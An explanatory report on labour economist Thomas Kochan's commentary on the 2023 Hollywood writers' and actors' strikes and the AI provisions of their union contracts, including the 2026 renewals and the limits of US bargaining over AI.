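# Thomas Kochan on the 2023 Hollywood Strikes and Bargaining over AI

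## The 2023 Hollywood strikes and what the contracts say about AI

Thomas Kochan is an emeritus professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management who studies relations between employers, workers and unions. MIT Sloan's profile *Thomas Kochan* lists him as a past president of two professional associations in that field. Kochan called the AI clauses that Hollywood's writers won after their 2023 strike a breakthrough in collective bargaining, in which a union and one or more employers negotiate a binding contract on pay and working conditions.

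The Writers Guild of America (WGA) is the union of US film and television writers. Its eastern and western branches bargain together. SAG-AFTRA is the union of US screen actors and other performers. Both unions negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming companies, including Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros.

The AMPTP signs each contract on behalf of all its companies. In the WGA (2023) memorandum of agreement, it acts for the many employers listed in an appendix, and the networks ABC, CBS and NBCUniversal are also parties. A writer who leaves a Netflix series for a Disney film therefore works under the same basic rules. These rules set minimum terms, and a writer with a good agent can negotiate better ones. The contracts last roughly three years, union members vote on whether to accept them, and many disputes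 under them go to arbitration, where a neutral outsider makes a binding ruling. US labour law also requires an employer to negotiate over "mandatory subjects of bargaining", such as wages, if the union asks. The employer must negotiate in good faith but does not have to agree, and a union whose contract has expired can strike in support of its demands.

### The strikes

The writers' old contract expired on 1 May 2023. *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*, by the law firm Akin Gump, gives 2 May as the start of the strike. The two sides reached a tentative deal on 24 September. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) noted that writers could return to work from 27 September, which makes the strike 148 days long. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, 99% of the WGA's members ratified the deal on 9 October.

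The actors walked out on 14 July, so both unions were on strike at once for more than ten weeks. The actors' strike lasted 118 days, according to a union statement in TV Technology's *SAG-AFTRA National Board Approves Tentative Agreement*. It ended and the new contract took effect on 9 November, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections* reported. The actors approved their contract by a smaller margin than the writers did theirs, with 78.33% in favour on a turnout of 38.15%, according to NYCCLC's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve 2023 TV/Theatrical Contracts Tentative Agreement*.

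Much of the dispute was about streaming. Writers and performers receive residuals, which are payments when their work is shown again. On streaming services the writers' residual was a fixed sum, so a hit earned its writer no more in residuals than a flop. According to the WGA (2023) list of open issues, dated 1 May 2023, the guild asked for a residual tied to viewership, and the AMPTP rejected the proposal and refused to make a counter-offer. The AMPTP also refused the guild's request for a minimum number of writers on each series. The guild estimated that its proposals were worth about $429 million a year to writers and the AMPTP's offer about $86 million.

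AI was a late addition to the guild's demands. The idea first came up in November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month. Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request, suddenly looked able to draft a script. The guild feared that a studio could feed Nora Ephron's screenplays into a system and get a "new" script in her voice, which the screenwriter John August called the "Nora Ephron Problem." The guild proposed that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that its output not serve as source material, and that nobody use members' scripts to train AI. The AMPTP rejected all three proposals and offered annual meetings on new technology instead.

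Both unions won substantial financial concessions from the studios. According to the WGA's summary, its final deal includes a bonus for streaming shows that at least 20% of a service's domestic subscribers watch within 90 days. The bonus is $16,415 for a one-hour episode on the largest services. The deal also sets minimum staffing for writers' rooms. SAG-AFTRA (2023) valued its own deal at more than $1 billion in new wages and benefit funding.

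### The writers' clauses

The writers' AI terms are in Article 72, which was new in 2023. It covers generative AI (its examples include ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney) but not the "traditional AI" that studios already used for visual effects.

Under the first AI rule in the writers' contract, the companies agreed that an AI system cannot be a "writer" because it is not a person. They also agreed that text it produces is not "literary material", the contract's term for the stories, outlines and scripts that writers deliver. Minimum pay and screen credit both depend on what counts as literary material. The rule does not stop a studio from generating a script with AI, and the next clause covers a studio that has done so and wants a human writer to work from the result.

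In that case the studio must tell the writer that the text came from AI. The text also has no effect on three things that an earlier document would normally affect:

- **Pay.** The AI text is not "assigned material", such as a novel or story that the studio supplies as a starting point. Assigned material lowers the minimum fee, since the writer has less to invent.
- **Credit.** It is not "source material", the existing work that a script adapts, and so it cannot reduce the writer's credit.
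- **Separated rights.** It cannot disqualify the writer from these, which the Authors Guild, an association of book authors and other writers, explains as the right to exploit one's work in other formats, such as a stage play or a book.

Separated rights matter more in film than an outsider might expect because the studios own the copyright in scripts, as August pointed out soon after the writers' strike. Screenwriters instead have a set of contractual rights that their union has negotiated over decades.

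The clause applies only to AI text that nobody has yet published or exploited. A studio could otherwise publish an AI story and then hand it over as an ordinary published work, so the companies also promised not to evade the clause by publishing AI text.

The contract requires a studio to disclose AI-generated text when it gives the text to a writer and tells them to base a script on it. *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, the WGA's guide for members, describes a slightly broader duty that also covers AI-generated notes on a script. Where the guild's summary of the deal differs from the contract, the contract language prevails.

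Writers may use AI if the company consents, and they must then follow its policies on matters such as privacy and copyright. The company can refuse, for instance because AI text might weaken its copyright in the finished film. If a writer uses AI with permission, the script still counts as literary material, so the writer's pay and credit are not reduced. A company may not require writers, as a condition of employment, to write with a program such as ChatGPT, but it may require them to use software that produces no script text, such as a plagiarism detector.

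The guild did not get the ban it had proposed on training AI with writers' scripts. Both sides acknowledged in the contract that the law was uncertain, and they reserved their rights. Writers who have kept certain rights in their scripts, and the guild on their behalf, can still argue that training AI on those scripts infringes those rights.

Finally, if the guild asks, each company must meet with it at least twice a year to discuss how the company uses and intends to use generative AI. These meetings are subject to confidentiality agreements, and the guild keeps its separate right under federal labour law to demand information it needs to enforce the article. The guild's 2026 contract preserves all of the 2023 terms, according to the WGA's members' page *Artificial Intelligence*.

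### One AI draft, with and without the clause

The first worked example in Article 72 shows how the definitions affect writers' pay. A studio generates a complete screenplay with AI, gives it to Writer A with no other material, and asks for a rewrite. Under the contract, this counts as a first draft even though the studio asked for a rewrite. The studio owes at least the minimum for a screenplay and an extra payment due when the studio has supplied no assigned material.

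The example identifies the two sums only by clause number. The WGA contract of 2020 shows which fees those numbers refer to, and WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* gives the new rates. For a film costing $5 million or more, between 25 September 2023 and 1 May 2024, the calculation is:

| | Minimum fee |
|---|---|
| Screenplay, without a separate treatment (a prose outline) | $95,951 |
| Extra payment, no assigned material | $21,328 |
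| **Total for Writer A under Article 72** | **$117,279** |
| Rewrite of an existing screenplay | $42,653 |

The last row shows roughly what Writer A could have been paid without the clause. Earlier contracts had no rule about AI text, so a studio could have argued that it already had a screenplay and was hiring a writer to revise it. If that argument had succeeded, the minimum would have fallen by $74,626, to a little over a third of the full amount. The studio could also have made the weaker claim that the AI text was a story for Writer A to adapt, in which case the writer would have lost only the extra $21,328.

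Credit works in a similar way. Under Article 72 the AI draft does not count, so Writer A is the first writer of the screenplay and is still eligible for separated rights. Without Article 72, the studio could have presented the film as an adaptation of existing material and Writer A as one of its revisers. That would have put the separated rights in doubt, and perhaps some later income too, because some residuals go only to credited writers.

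In the contract's example, the studio then gives Writer A's script to Writer B for another rewrite. Because Writer B is revising a person's work, the ordinary rewrite minimum of $42,653 applies, and Writer A's script counts when the credits are decided.

In a similar example for television, a studio that supplies an AI-generated story and asks for a script based on it must pay the minimum for both story and script.

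### The actors' clauses

Performers worried mainly about being copied. A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a real performer's voice or likeness, and the SAG-AFTRA (2023) memorandum of agreement sets different rules depending on how the replica is made. The performer helps create an "employment-based" replica while working on a film, usually by sitting for a scan. A studio makes an "independently created" replica without the performer's participation and uses it in a film the performer never worked on.

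Before a scan, the studio must normally give 48 hours' notice and get the performer's consent. The consent must be in a passage that the performer signs or initials separately from the rest of the contract. Time spent on the scan counts as work time. The studio also needs consent to put the replica into new scenes, and its request must include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. It does not need consent if the scene stays substantially as the performer played it, or for routine post-production work such as reducing noise and matching lip movements to a foreign-language dub. A similar consent rule, with the same exceptions, covers digital changes to a performance already on film.

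When a replica replaces a performer's work, the producer estimates in good faith how many days the performer would have needed to play the scenes in person, and pays for those days at the performer's daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher. If an actor works for one day and a replica then fills scenes that would have taken four more, the actor would ordinarily receive five days' pay, plus any residuals that the same scenes would have earned in person. A performer gets no extra pay if their fee would already have covered the additional days, or if the replica only moves them from the front seat of a car to the back in a scene they actually played.

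The studio must get consent again and bargain separately to use the replica in a different film, and the pay cannot fall below the minimum rate for a day performer. It cannot get that consent when it first hires the performer, except for named projects in a planned group such as a trilogy. Independently created replicas also require consent and bargaining, but the contract sets no minimum price for them. The contract does not require consent for uses that the First Amendment protects, such as satire or a biographical film. Consent that a performer gave while alive continues after death unless the performer limited it. If no consent carries over, the studio must seek it from the performer's representative or, failing that, from the union.

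Background actors, who fill out crowds and street scenes, have much the same consent rights, but the payment for making a replica also covers its use in the same film. A separate rule protects their jobs. Each contract sets a number of background places that studios must fill on union terms, and SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a guide for members, explains that replicas cannot take those places. If a studio uses a background actor's replica in a speaking or other principal role, it must pay the actor as a principal for the days the part would have taken. The employer owns the scan, according to SAG-AFTRA's bulletin *A.I. Background Basics* (2024), but cannot use it without the actor's consent and, in most cases, further payment. The bulletin also describes the use of a replica as a mandatory subject of bargaining.

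A "synthetic performer" is an AI-generated figure that looks human but isn't recognisable as any particular person and isn't voiced by one. If a studio wants to use one in a human role that it would otherwise have given to a union performer, it must notify SAG-AFTRA and give the union a chance to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". This rule doesn't cover non-human characters. If someone prompts an AI system with an actor's name and a facial feature, such as the eyes, and the result has recognisable features of that actor, the studio needs the actor's consent and must bargain with the actor directly. Claims under any of these provisions go to arbitration, where the only remedy is money.

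The actors' contract also requires producers to meet the union regularly to discuss what payment, if any, performers should get when a studio uses their recorded work to train AI that makes synthetic performers. Each producer must also meet the union at least twice a year, on request and in confidence, about its current and planned uses of generative AI. The two sides agreed to start negotiating new generative AI terms six months before the contract's expiry date of 30 June 2026.

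## What Kochan said about the strikes and the contracts

Kochan has said little publicly about Hollywood. He discussed it in some lines of a September 2023 essay, in a newspaper interview later that month, and in two paragraphs of a paper written with five co-authors. He also mentioned it in passing in a magazine article and a 2026 report, both co-written.

One reason may be Kochan's rule about commenting on live disputes. In an 18 September 2023 interview on Princeton University's podcast *The Work Goes On* (2023), he recalled the advice of Nathan Feinsinger, a mediator who had taught him at the University of Wisconsin. Feinsinger told the class that people outside a negotiation don't know what is going on, and that people inside it shouldn't talk to the press. Kochan relaxed the rule during a strike at Eastern Airlines, when he thought finance commentators were getting half the story wrong,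 and began writing articles to explain what was at stake in such disputes. He still avoids declaring winners or telling the parties what to do. Both Hollywood unions were on strike when he gave the interview, but he discussed that month's car workers' strike and not theirs.

### The Labor Day essay and the Treaty of Detroit

US Labor Day fell on 4 September in 2023, four months into the writers' strike and seven weeks into the actors'. In his holiday essay *Why this Labor Day Is different*, Kochan predicted that historians would call 2023 the year of labour's discontent. Hollywood was one of many examples. The Teamsters union had used the threat of a strike to win a large pay rise at the delivery company UPS, and strikes were looming in the car industry and health care.

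Kochan wrote that the central issue in Hollywood was how to restructure pay now that streaming was cutting the residuals writers and actors used to earn from reruns. He treated AI as a secondary issue and a matter for the future. He wrote that as generative AI reached entertainment and other industries, workers would need "more proactive technology agreements" that gave them and their unions a more direct and powerful voice in how employers design and use new technology. A voice in design would let workers influence what the tools are for, whereas the guild's three AI proposals would have ruled out particular uses of AI.

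Kochan then asked whether the year's disputes were a brief show of militancy or the start of a new "social contract", meaning widely accepted norms about what employers and workers owe each other. He cited as a precedent the Treaty of Detroit, which General Motors and the United Auto Workers negotiated between 1948 and 1950.

The treaty's wage formula combined a cost-of-living escalator, which raised pay in line with prices, with an "annual improvement factor", which raised it further to reflect growth in national productivity. If prices rose by 3% in a year and productivity by 2%, pay would go up by about 5%, and a worker could buy about 2% more than before. In return, as Kochan explained on the Princeton University podcast, the union would stay out of managerial decisions.

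Kochan said the General Motors formula soon became the norm for union contracts at other car companies and then across the economy, and nonunion companies came under pressure to match it. Unions later built on it to negotiate pensions, health insurance and income security when a wave of automation was expected. Wages and productivity rose together from the 1950s through the 1970s, then stopped doing so.

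The precedent shows how one contract can raise standards for millions of people who had no part in negotiating it, if other employers copy its terms. Kochan's hopes for 2023 likewise depended on the activism continuing and on its results leading other workers, unions and employers to match them. He also cited obstacles, noting that about 60% of workers feared retaliation if they tried to organise and that about a third of new unions still had no contract three years after winning their vote.

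The comparison fits Hollywood's AI clauses only in part. Kochan drew it before the clauses existed, and he was asking about a whole year of disputes. The terms also differ, since the union in Detroit gave up its claim to a say in management in exchange for a wage formula, while a technology agreement gives workers a say in decisions that managers usually make alone. Kochan recognised that a new social contract would have to cover more than wages. Workers want a voice on technology, he said on the podcast, "not to resist it, but to help shape it". The treaty is therefore a more useful precedent for how a contract's terms spread than for what an AI agreement should contain.

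### "A breakthrough in collective bargaining"

Boston Globe reporter Hiawatha Bray interviewed Kochan and another MIT professor, Thomas Malone, for an article published on 30 September, six days after the writers' tentative deal. Kochan called the deal "a breakthrough in collective bargaining" and said he had not seen such language in any other contract.

The history of bargaining over technology helps explain that judgement. *Bringing Worker Voice Into Generative AI* (Kochan, Armstrong and colleagues, 2023) lists what US employers and unions have long negotiated when technology changes jobs: retraining, the chance to bid for new positions, pay adjustments, severance and early retirement. Most of these terms help workers adjust after an employer has decided to adopt a technology. The writers' contract governs the use of the technology itself, because it sets the status of an AI draft before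 any studio gives one to a writer.

Kochan's remark concerned only the writers' deal, as the actors were still on strike. He was judging how new the deal was, before the guild's members had ratified it and before anyone could know how studios would behave under it. MIT News, in its notice of the article, quotes a much stronger claim, that the deal will protect screenwriters from losing their jobs to computers, but that is the newspaper's description, not Kochan's.

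Kochan also warned Bray that most companies without a union were not engaging their workers on AI, "and the workers have no rights, no redress."

### The December 2023 paper

Kochan's longest discussion of the contracts is in *Bringing Worker Voice Into Generative AI*, which he wrote with Ben Armstrong, Julie Shah, Emilio Castilla, Ben Likis and Martha Mangelsdorf, all of MIT. MIT's president and provost invited the paper for a series on generative AI and society.

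The authors drew on more than 50 interviews of 30 minutes to an hour, most of them held in the autumn of 2023. They spoke to 22 AI experts, more than 20 business leaders, eight labour leaders and five researchers who study how AI affects workers. They asked what had gone well or badly with generative AI, whether workers had been involved, and what the interviewees would recommend. They promised anonymity and coded the transcripts by theme. The interviewees were influential people from many industries, so the study is good evidence of the range of views among them but weak evidence of how common each view is. Few of the interviewees were union leaders.

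One of the eight, who came from the entertainment industry, was more guarded about the new contracts than Kochan had been in the Globe. This person said the deal covered Hollywood's eight biggest employers, but that those companies were not the main developers of AI: "We have no deal with OpenAI, with Microsoft, with Facebook."

Kochan and colleagues take the writers' terms from a New York Times essay by Adam Seth Litwin, a scholar of industrial relations, and the actors' terms from the union's memorandum of agreement. They present the two contracts as a sign of change. US unions have struggled to influence technology at an early stage, they explain, because few American workers have a union, employers have no legal duty to negotiate over the decision to introduce a new technology, and most bargaining takes place at a single company or worksite. In Hollywood, by contrast, two unions negotiated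 over AI with employers across an industry.

Their summary of the writers' contract follows its main terms on pay, credit and writers' own use of AI. They also note that studios still own the copyright in what writers produce with AI's help. They go further than the contract when they write that studios cannot use AI in place of a credited and paid guild member, because Article 72 does not forbid a studio to generate a script with AI. They say the actors' terms require approval and payment, but do not mention the exceptions.

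Kochan and his coauthors also argue that the writers' deal suits the studios. Material made only by AI cannot be copyrighted, so rivals could freely copy a script that no person wrote. Studios make their money from exclusive rights in their films, which gives them their own reason to want a human author. The rule that secures a writer's credit therefore also helps to protect the studio's property.

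This is a good reason for a studio to keep a person involved, but it doesn't determine that person's pay. A studio could satisfy its lawyers by hiring someone to substantially rewrite an AI draft and paying only the rewrite fee. Copyright law alone would not prevent this, but the contract does by requiring the studio to pay for a first draft.

### Why Kochan expects employers to gain

The idea that one agreement can serve both sides comes from a view Kochan held well before the strikes, part of which is that technology has no fixed effect on work. "Technologies do not develop deterministically," Kochan said in *Organizations need to integrate worker voices to maximize generative AI’s benefits*, an August 2024 MIT AeroAstro release about the paper. The same system may replace staff at one company and assist them at another, depending on how each company divides up its tasks. If so, workers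 can gain from bargaining over AI because the outcome is still open.

Employers also do better when workers help make those choices. An AI expert told Kochan and others about a colleague who had built a better tool for detecting breast cancer but could not get hospitals to adopt it. The colleague was puzzled because the tool could replace all the radiologists. The expert pointed out that radiologists were unlikely to rush to adopt a tool that would replace them. Workers can block a tool they fear, and they also know things about their jobs that its designers do not. Carmakers learned the value of that knowledge from Toyota, whose production system relied on employees' ideas for improving new machinery.

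In *The Labor-Savvy Leader*, a Harvard Business Review article for executives, Bahat, Kochan and Rubenstein (2023) argued that companies get the best returns on new technology when they combine it with training, worker input and changes to work processes. One of their examples is the health care company Kaiser Permanente, which trained managers and union representatives to work together and avoided job losses when it moved to electronic medical records. They also named SAG-AFTRA among the unions bargaining for advance notice of technology plans and for worker input into design. The article appeared in the July–August issue, according to MIT Sloan's *In New Harvard Business Review Article, Kochan Advises Executives to Become “Labor-Savvy”*, so this mention of the actors' union predates the Labor Day essay.

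The article offers advice and does not test its claims. Hollywood is also a harder case than most of its examples. A nurse and a hospital both benefit from a working records system, but a studio that hoped to save money with AI drafts has less in common with a writer whose fee depends on those drafts not counting. This is why the copyright argument matters so much to the claim of mutual gain. The length of the strikes is less of a problem for Kochan's view. Bahat and colleagues argued that strong unions, including those able to strike as a last resort, make the most valuable partners because power is more evenly balanced.

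In their December 2023 paper, Kochan and his co-authors wrote that Microsoft's new partnership with several unions "may be a good model" for further discussions between workers and developers. They did not present Hollywood as a model for others to follow. MIT Sloan's summary of the paper, *Generative AI and Worker Voice*, keeps the same distinction and cites the Hollywood contracts as examples of unions' growing interest and capacity. "Breakthrough" is therefore a safer word than "model" for Kochan's view of the writers' deal, though he and his co-authors use the word freely and also called the Microsoft partnership "a major breakthrough."

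### Remarks since 2023

Kochan returned to the Treaty of Detroit in 2026, after Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI. In *Heeding the pope's call to ensure AI protects human dignity*, he again called for a new social contract with new norms for wages. He noted that union membership rose to about a third of the US workforce in the decade after 1935 and was now back to about 10%. The treaty's influence is therefore harder to repeat, because fewer employers now bargain with a union that asks them to match a good contract.

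The essay lists several promising agreements on AI and automation but leaves out Hollywood. There is little to infer from the omission, because the essay is short and Kochan knew two of his examples first-hand. He mediated the negotiations at Fenway Park, the baseball stadium in Boston, and observed those at Kaiser Permanente.

In *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, a July 2026 report on the Kaiser negotiations, Kochan, Kelly and Minster describe the SAG-AFTRA and WGA contracts as "highly publicized sector-wide agreements" and include them among the deals that Kaiser and its unions should watch and learn from. The executive summary also cites the contracts as evidence of a growing movement towards "worker-centered AI". They disclose that the AI program Claude wrote the first draft of the summary, which they then edited, so the body of the report is the better guide to their views.

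That passage follows an admission that the Kaiser agreement pays less attention to "guardrails to protect employees". The authors do not say which Hollywood clauses Kaiser might borrow, but rules on consent, pay and credit are such guardrails. Kaiser's agreement sets up a joint task force and uses existing workplace teams to gather ideas about AI from staff. They write that this gives workers a more regular collective voice in the design and use of AI than the authors have seen in other agreements. They do not single out Hollywood in that comparison, though the contracts there promise only periodic meetings between each company and the union. By this standard, the Hollywood unions won firm protections but a smaller part in shaping the technology than Kochan had called for on Labor Day 2023.

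## Whether the contracts gave writers and actors control over AI

The contract does not give writers a veto over their own replacement by AI. They would have one if, as Kochan and colleagues wrote, studios could not use AI in place of a paid guild member. Kochan judged the writers' terms to be new, but new terms can still leave the employer free to decide whether to use AI.

### What the writers' clauses leave open

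Article 72 does not require studios to hire a writer. Its rules on pay, credit and disclosure apply when a studio gives AI text to a writer, so they do not cover a studio that films an AI script without hiring one. A studio that hires a writer to revise an AI draft saves nothing on the minimum fee, but a studio that could film the draft unrevised would save the whole fee.

The main obstacles to doing so lie outside Article 72. Copyright in text that no person wrote is weak, and the guild would probably fight the studio. The guild also won staffing minimums for television writers in the same deal. Since an AI system cannot be a "writer" under the contract, a studio presumably could not use one to fill a required place in a writers' room.

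A commentary on OnLabor, a labour law blog, counted the studios' "continuing ability to experiment with AI technology" among the things the 2023 contracts protected. One argument for accepting this comes from an essay on the writers' deal in the newspaper DT Next, which says that unions that simply resist new technology are defeated. Its example is News International, which in 1986 secretly moved its London newspapers to a computerised plant and dismissed about 6,000 print workers. Their union had resisted the change instead of negotiating a gradual transition, and the workers left with nothing. One lost dispute does not prove a rule, but the writers' experience is consistent with it. They asked for a ban on AI-written scripts and did not get one after 148 days on strike.

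### The record since 2023

The guild's account of how the clauses have worked is reassuring but gives little detail. In 2025 its magazine, Written By, reported that the guild had met individually with every major studio about AI and had seen no evidence that the studios were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work from such material.

The clauses may have deterred the studios, or the studios may not yet have wanted AI scripts. The guild's evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations. It comes largely from meetings with the companies and members' reports, neither of which would reliably reveal AI text that never reached a writer. Members have also encountered uses of AI that the script rules barely cover. The guild advises them to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings on Zoom, because a transcript amounts to leaving written material behind for free.

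Arbitrated disputes would be better evidence, because an arbitrator has to decide what a clause means. No grievance or arbitration award under either union's 2023 AI terms is publicly known, though some disputes may have been settled privately. Academic work has not provided this evidence either. In *Hollywood Workers vs Tech*, an MIT thesis, Cmehil-Warn (2024) examined the two agreements using theories of creative labour and then measured the tone of news coverage of the strikes, with inconclusive results.

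### Actors and the freedom to refuse

The consent rules for replicas give performers a right to refuse that writers lack, but some members questioned how freely performers could say no. Satu Runa, an actor and director, told The New Republic that producers "can make it a condition of employment" and that many actors would agree because they had so little power.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, compared the request to asking a performer to relocate for a project. He argued that a performer who already has the job can refuse a replica and the studio must still pay them, according to Chiriguayo's *Inside the SAG-AFTRA’s contract’s AI language*, an article for the radio station KCRW. His argument only partly answers Runa, because the pressure is greatest before the performer has the job, when an actor who refuses a scan may lose the part to someone who agrees.

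Nicole Cyrille, a non-voting member of the negotiating committee, pointed out that consent covers one film or episode at a time unless the producer gives a "reasonably specific" description of a future use. A performer who thinks a studio has exceeded that consent can file a grievance. Runa expected more grievances than the union could handle. A performer who wins gets money but no assurance that the studio will delete the likeness. Actors who earn more than $80,000 for a film get no extra pay for a replica.

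Consent requirements do not protect actors who have not been copied. Justine Bateman, who advised the actors' union on AI during the negotiations, wanted the contract to reserve human characters for human performers. She noted that the writers' and directors' unions had won definitions of their members as human. Her proposal was stronger than the writers' definition. The rule that AI cannot be a "writer" protects pay because a person revises the AI text and collects the fee, whereas a synthetic performer takes the whole role and leaves no actor to be paid.

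The union got notice and a right to bargain, but not a ban. Crabtree-Ireland replied that no other union had won a ban either, and that members were moving from a "blank page" to more than a dozen pages of limits. Melissa Medína, a voice actor who used to work in technology, raised a case that those limits handle badly, in which an AI system blends many actors' faces into one that resembles none of them. The duty to get an individual's consent depends on recognisable features, so it least protects actors whose faces are not well known.

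The union told members who wanted a complete ban that it had aimed for guardrails, and that federal law limits it to bargaining over mandatory subjects. The law is probably not the whole explanation, because the union treats the use of replicas as a mandatory subject, and losing roles to synthetic performers plainly affects members' work. Bargaining power mattered too. Kate Bond, a strike captain, recalled a negotiating committee member telling her that the committee didn't feel members could hold out any longer.

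### Training, and the companies that signed nothing

Neither contract settled whether studios or AI companies may train systems on members' work. Fortune (2023) noted that the writers' deal did not stop studios from training AI on scripts they own. SAG-AFTRA told its members that training was a "complicated legal issue" before the courts, and said it could return to the subject if the courts and the US Copyright Office found that training requires consent. Waiting made some sense, because conceding the point in 2023 might have given away a right that a court later recognised, but it left the union's members with no contractual say over training in the meantime.

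Even a ban would have bound only the companies that signed it. The entertainment labour leader told Kochan and colleagues that the union had no deal with OpenAI, but that work was continuing "on a governmental policy level" to protect members from such companies. Pearce (2026), in *The fight that Hollywood and newsrooms have in common*, attributes the same problem to a lack of leverage. Technology platforms profit from the work of writers and actors but do not employ them, so a company like OpenAI has no reason to fear a strike by them.

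The Writers Guild has tried to act against the AI companies through the studios, which own the copyright in members' scripts and so have the stronger legal claim. After the strike, according to Written By, the guild confronted the studios' chief executives over their failure to act against what it calls theft and urged them to "come off the sidelines". It has also endorsed a federal bill that would make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on.

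This strategy relies on employers to defend their writers' work, but their interests only partly overlap with the writers', since a studio can sell an AI company a licence instead of suing it. TheWrap reported that in December 2025 both unions raised concerns about a $1 billion licensing deal between Disney and OpenAI. In a statement reprinted by Fanboy Factor, SAG-AFTRA acknowledged assurances from both companies and mentioned "months of frank discussions" with OpenAI. The actors' union was therefore talking to an AI developer by then, but it cannot take an assurance from OpenAI to arbitration.

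### What the 2026 contracts added

The writers' next contract, which runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030, keeps the 2023 AI rules and adds one on licensing. Under the WGA (2026) memorandum of agreement, a company must notify the guild in writing if it grants an unaffiliated company a paid licence to train a public-facing commercial AI system on members' scripts. The guild can then ask for a confidential meeting about the licence, "including remuneration, if any".

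A studio owes no notice under this rule if it trains its own internal system or licenses scripts to an affiliate. The guild cannot block a licence or insist on a share of the fee, and the clause does not say that the studio must give notice before it signs. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* said licensing would become "slightly more onerous" for studios, which seems about right. The guild put its main effort into other issues. The WGA summary describes the writers' health fund as a key focus of the talks and projects at least $321 million in additional money for it.

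The actors changed more of their AI terms. The main changes appear in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026):

| | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from a film's own footage, without a scan | Status unclear | Same consent and pay rules as a replica made from a scan |
| Independently created replica | No minimum price | At least the day performer rate, plus residuals where a live performance would earn them |
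| Replica used to dub a performance into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts on or after 1 July 2027 |
| Synthetic performer in a human role | Notice and bargaining | Notice and bargaining on a strict schedule, and a test of "significant additional value" |
| Paid licence to train a public AI system on performances | No duty to give notice | Written notice, and a meeting on request |

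A studio may use a replica to alter a performance without fresh consent if the altered version stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". The new contract also narrows this exception to scripts that the performer received by the last day they performed the scene, so a studio cannot rewrite the scene later and claim that the replica is following the script. Producers must also have a business reason for scanning someone, but they need not volunteer it, and the requirement does little for an actor who fears losing a part by refusing a scan.

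The contract also bars studios from using a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. Without this rule, a studio with replicas of its cast might continue a production during a walkout, which would weaken the union's bargaining power on all its other demands.

Observers had expected the union to propose a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Any production using a synthetic performer would have to pay a union member's fee for the role into a compensation fund. The studios rejected the idea. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that two studio sources called the payment a nonstarter because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

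The studios agreed instead that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with both a live actor and a digital replica of one. If a producer wants a synthetic performer because a stunt is too dangerous, for example, the union can answer that a digital replica of a stunt performer, who would have rights to consent and payment, would do the job just as well. If the two sides cannot agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than an actor would have earned in the role.

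The contract does not define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland thinks the uncertainty will deter producers, because they would risk losing in arbitration and would have to allow about a month for it. But once an arbitrator accepts one producer's reason, studios could find the next case easier to win. The Tilly Tax would have set a known price for every synthetic role, whereas the price under the new test is uncertain and possibly higher. Under either arrangement, the union could make replacing actors expensive but could not forbid it.

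Terms that Kochan had not seen in any other contract in 2023 are becoming routine in Hollywood. The directors' 2026 contract requires transparency about licensing for AI training and strengthens directors' authority over AI-generated footage, according to *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, an overview by the employer-side law firm Jackson Lewis. Lang (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*, reported expanded AI terms for actors in television animation, and Ray (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, reported that members approved them that October.

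### Ratification without a strike

Neither union went on strike in 2026. The writers reached a deal after about three weeks of talks, according to OnLabor (2026), and a report in the San Mateo Daily Journal described the actors' negotiations as "drama-free". The 2023 strikes may have made these talks easier. Studios had wanted to leave AI until 2026, Fortune reported at the time, but the strikes put AI clauses in the contracts three years earlier. In 2026 the unions were amending existing clauses, which is usually easier than winning the first ones.

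Writers approved their contract with 90.38% of the vote, according to WGA (2026). Actors approved theirs with 91.42% on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Support among actors seems to have risen from 78.33% in 2023, but turnout had halved. Yes votes fell from about 30% of eligible members to about 18%, and no votes from about 8% to under 2%. The World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026) condemned both contracts as a "coordinated betrayal", though few members voted against either.

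Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three. According to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the studios proposed the longer term for stability, and the union agreed only after the employers made the extra year worthwhile. The extra year carries a particular risk for the AI terms. In 2023, SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* defended the union's first AI terms as "an important starting point" that it could build on two and a half years later. After 2026, the next scheduled chance to build on them is in 2030.

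## Whether other workers can bargain over AI in the same way

The Hollywood unions can reopen their AI terms in 2030 because they have contracts to renew and employers who must negotiate with them. Most US workers have neither. In their December 2023 paper, Kochan and colleagues blamed US unions' weak influence over new technology on low membership, the lack of a legal duty to bargain over its introduction, and bargaining that is mostly done one company at a time.

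### Few unions, bargaining one company at a time

The paper put union representation at about 10% of US workers and 6% of those in the private sector. The figures have changed little since. In 2025, 10.0% of all employees and 5.9% of private-sector employees belonged to a union, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members Summary* (2026). Another 1.8 million workers were covered by a union contract without reporting membership, which brings the share of workers represented by unions to 11.2%.

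Union membership is lowest in some of the industries where AI could change the most work. It was 0.8% in finance, 1.2% in insurance and 1.3% in professional and technical services. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) cites Brookings Institution researchers who call this the "Great Mismatch". Screenwriters are unusual in having both a white-collar job that AI threatens and a union that covers their industry.

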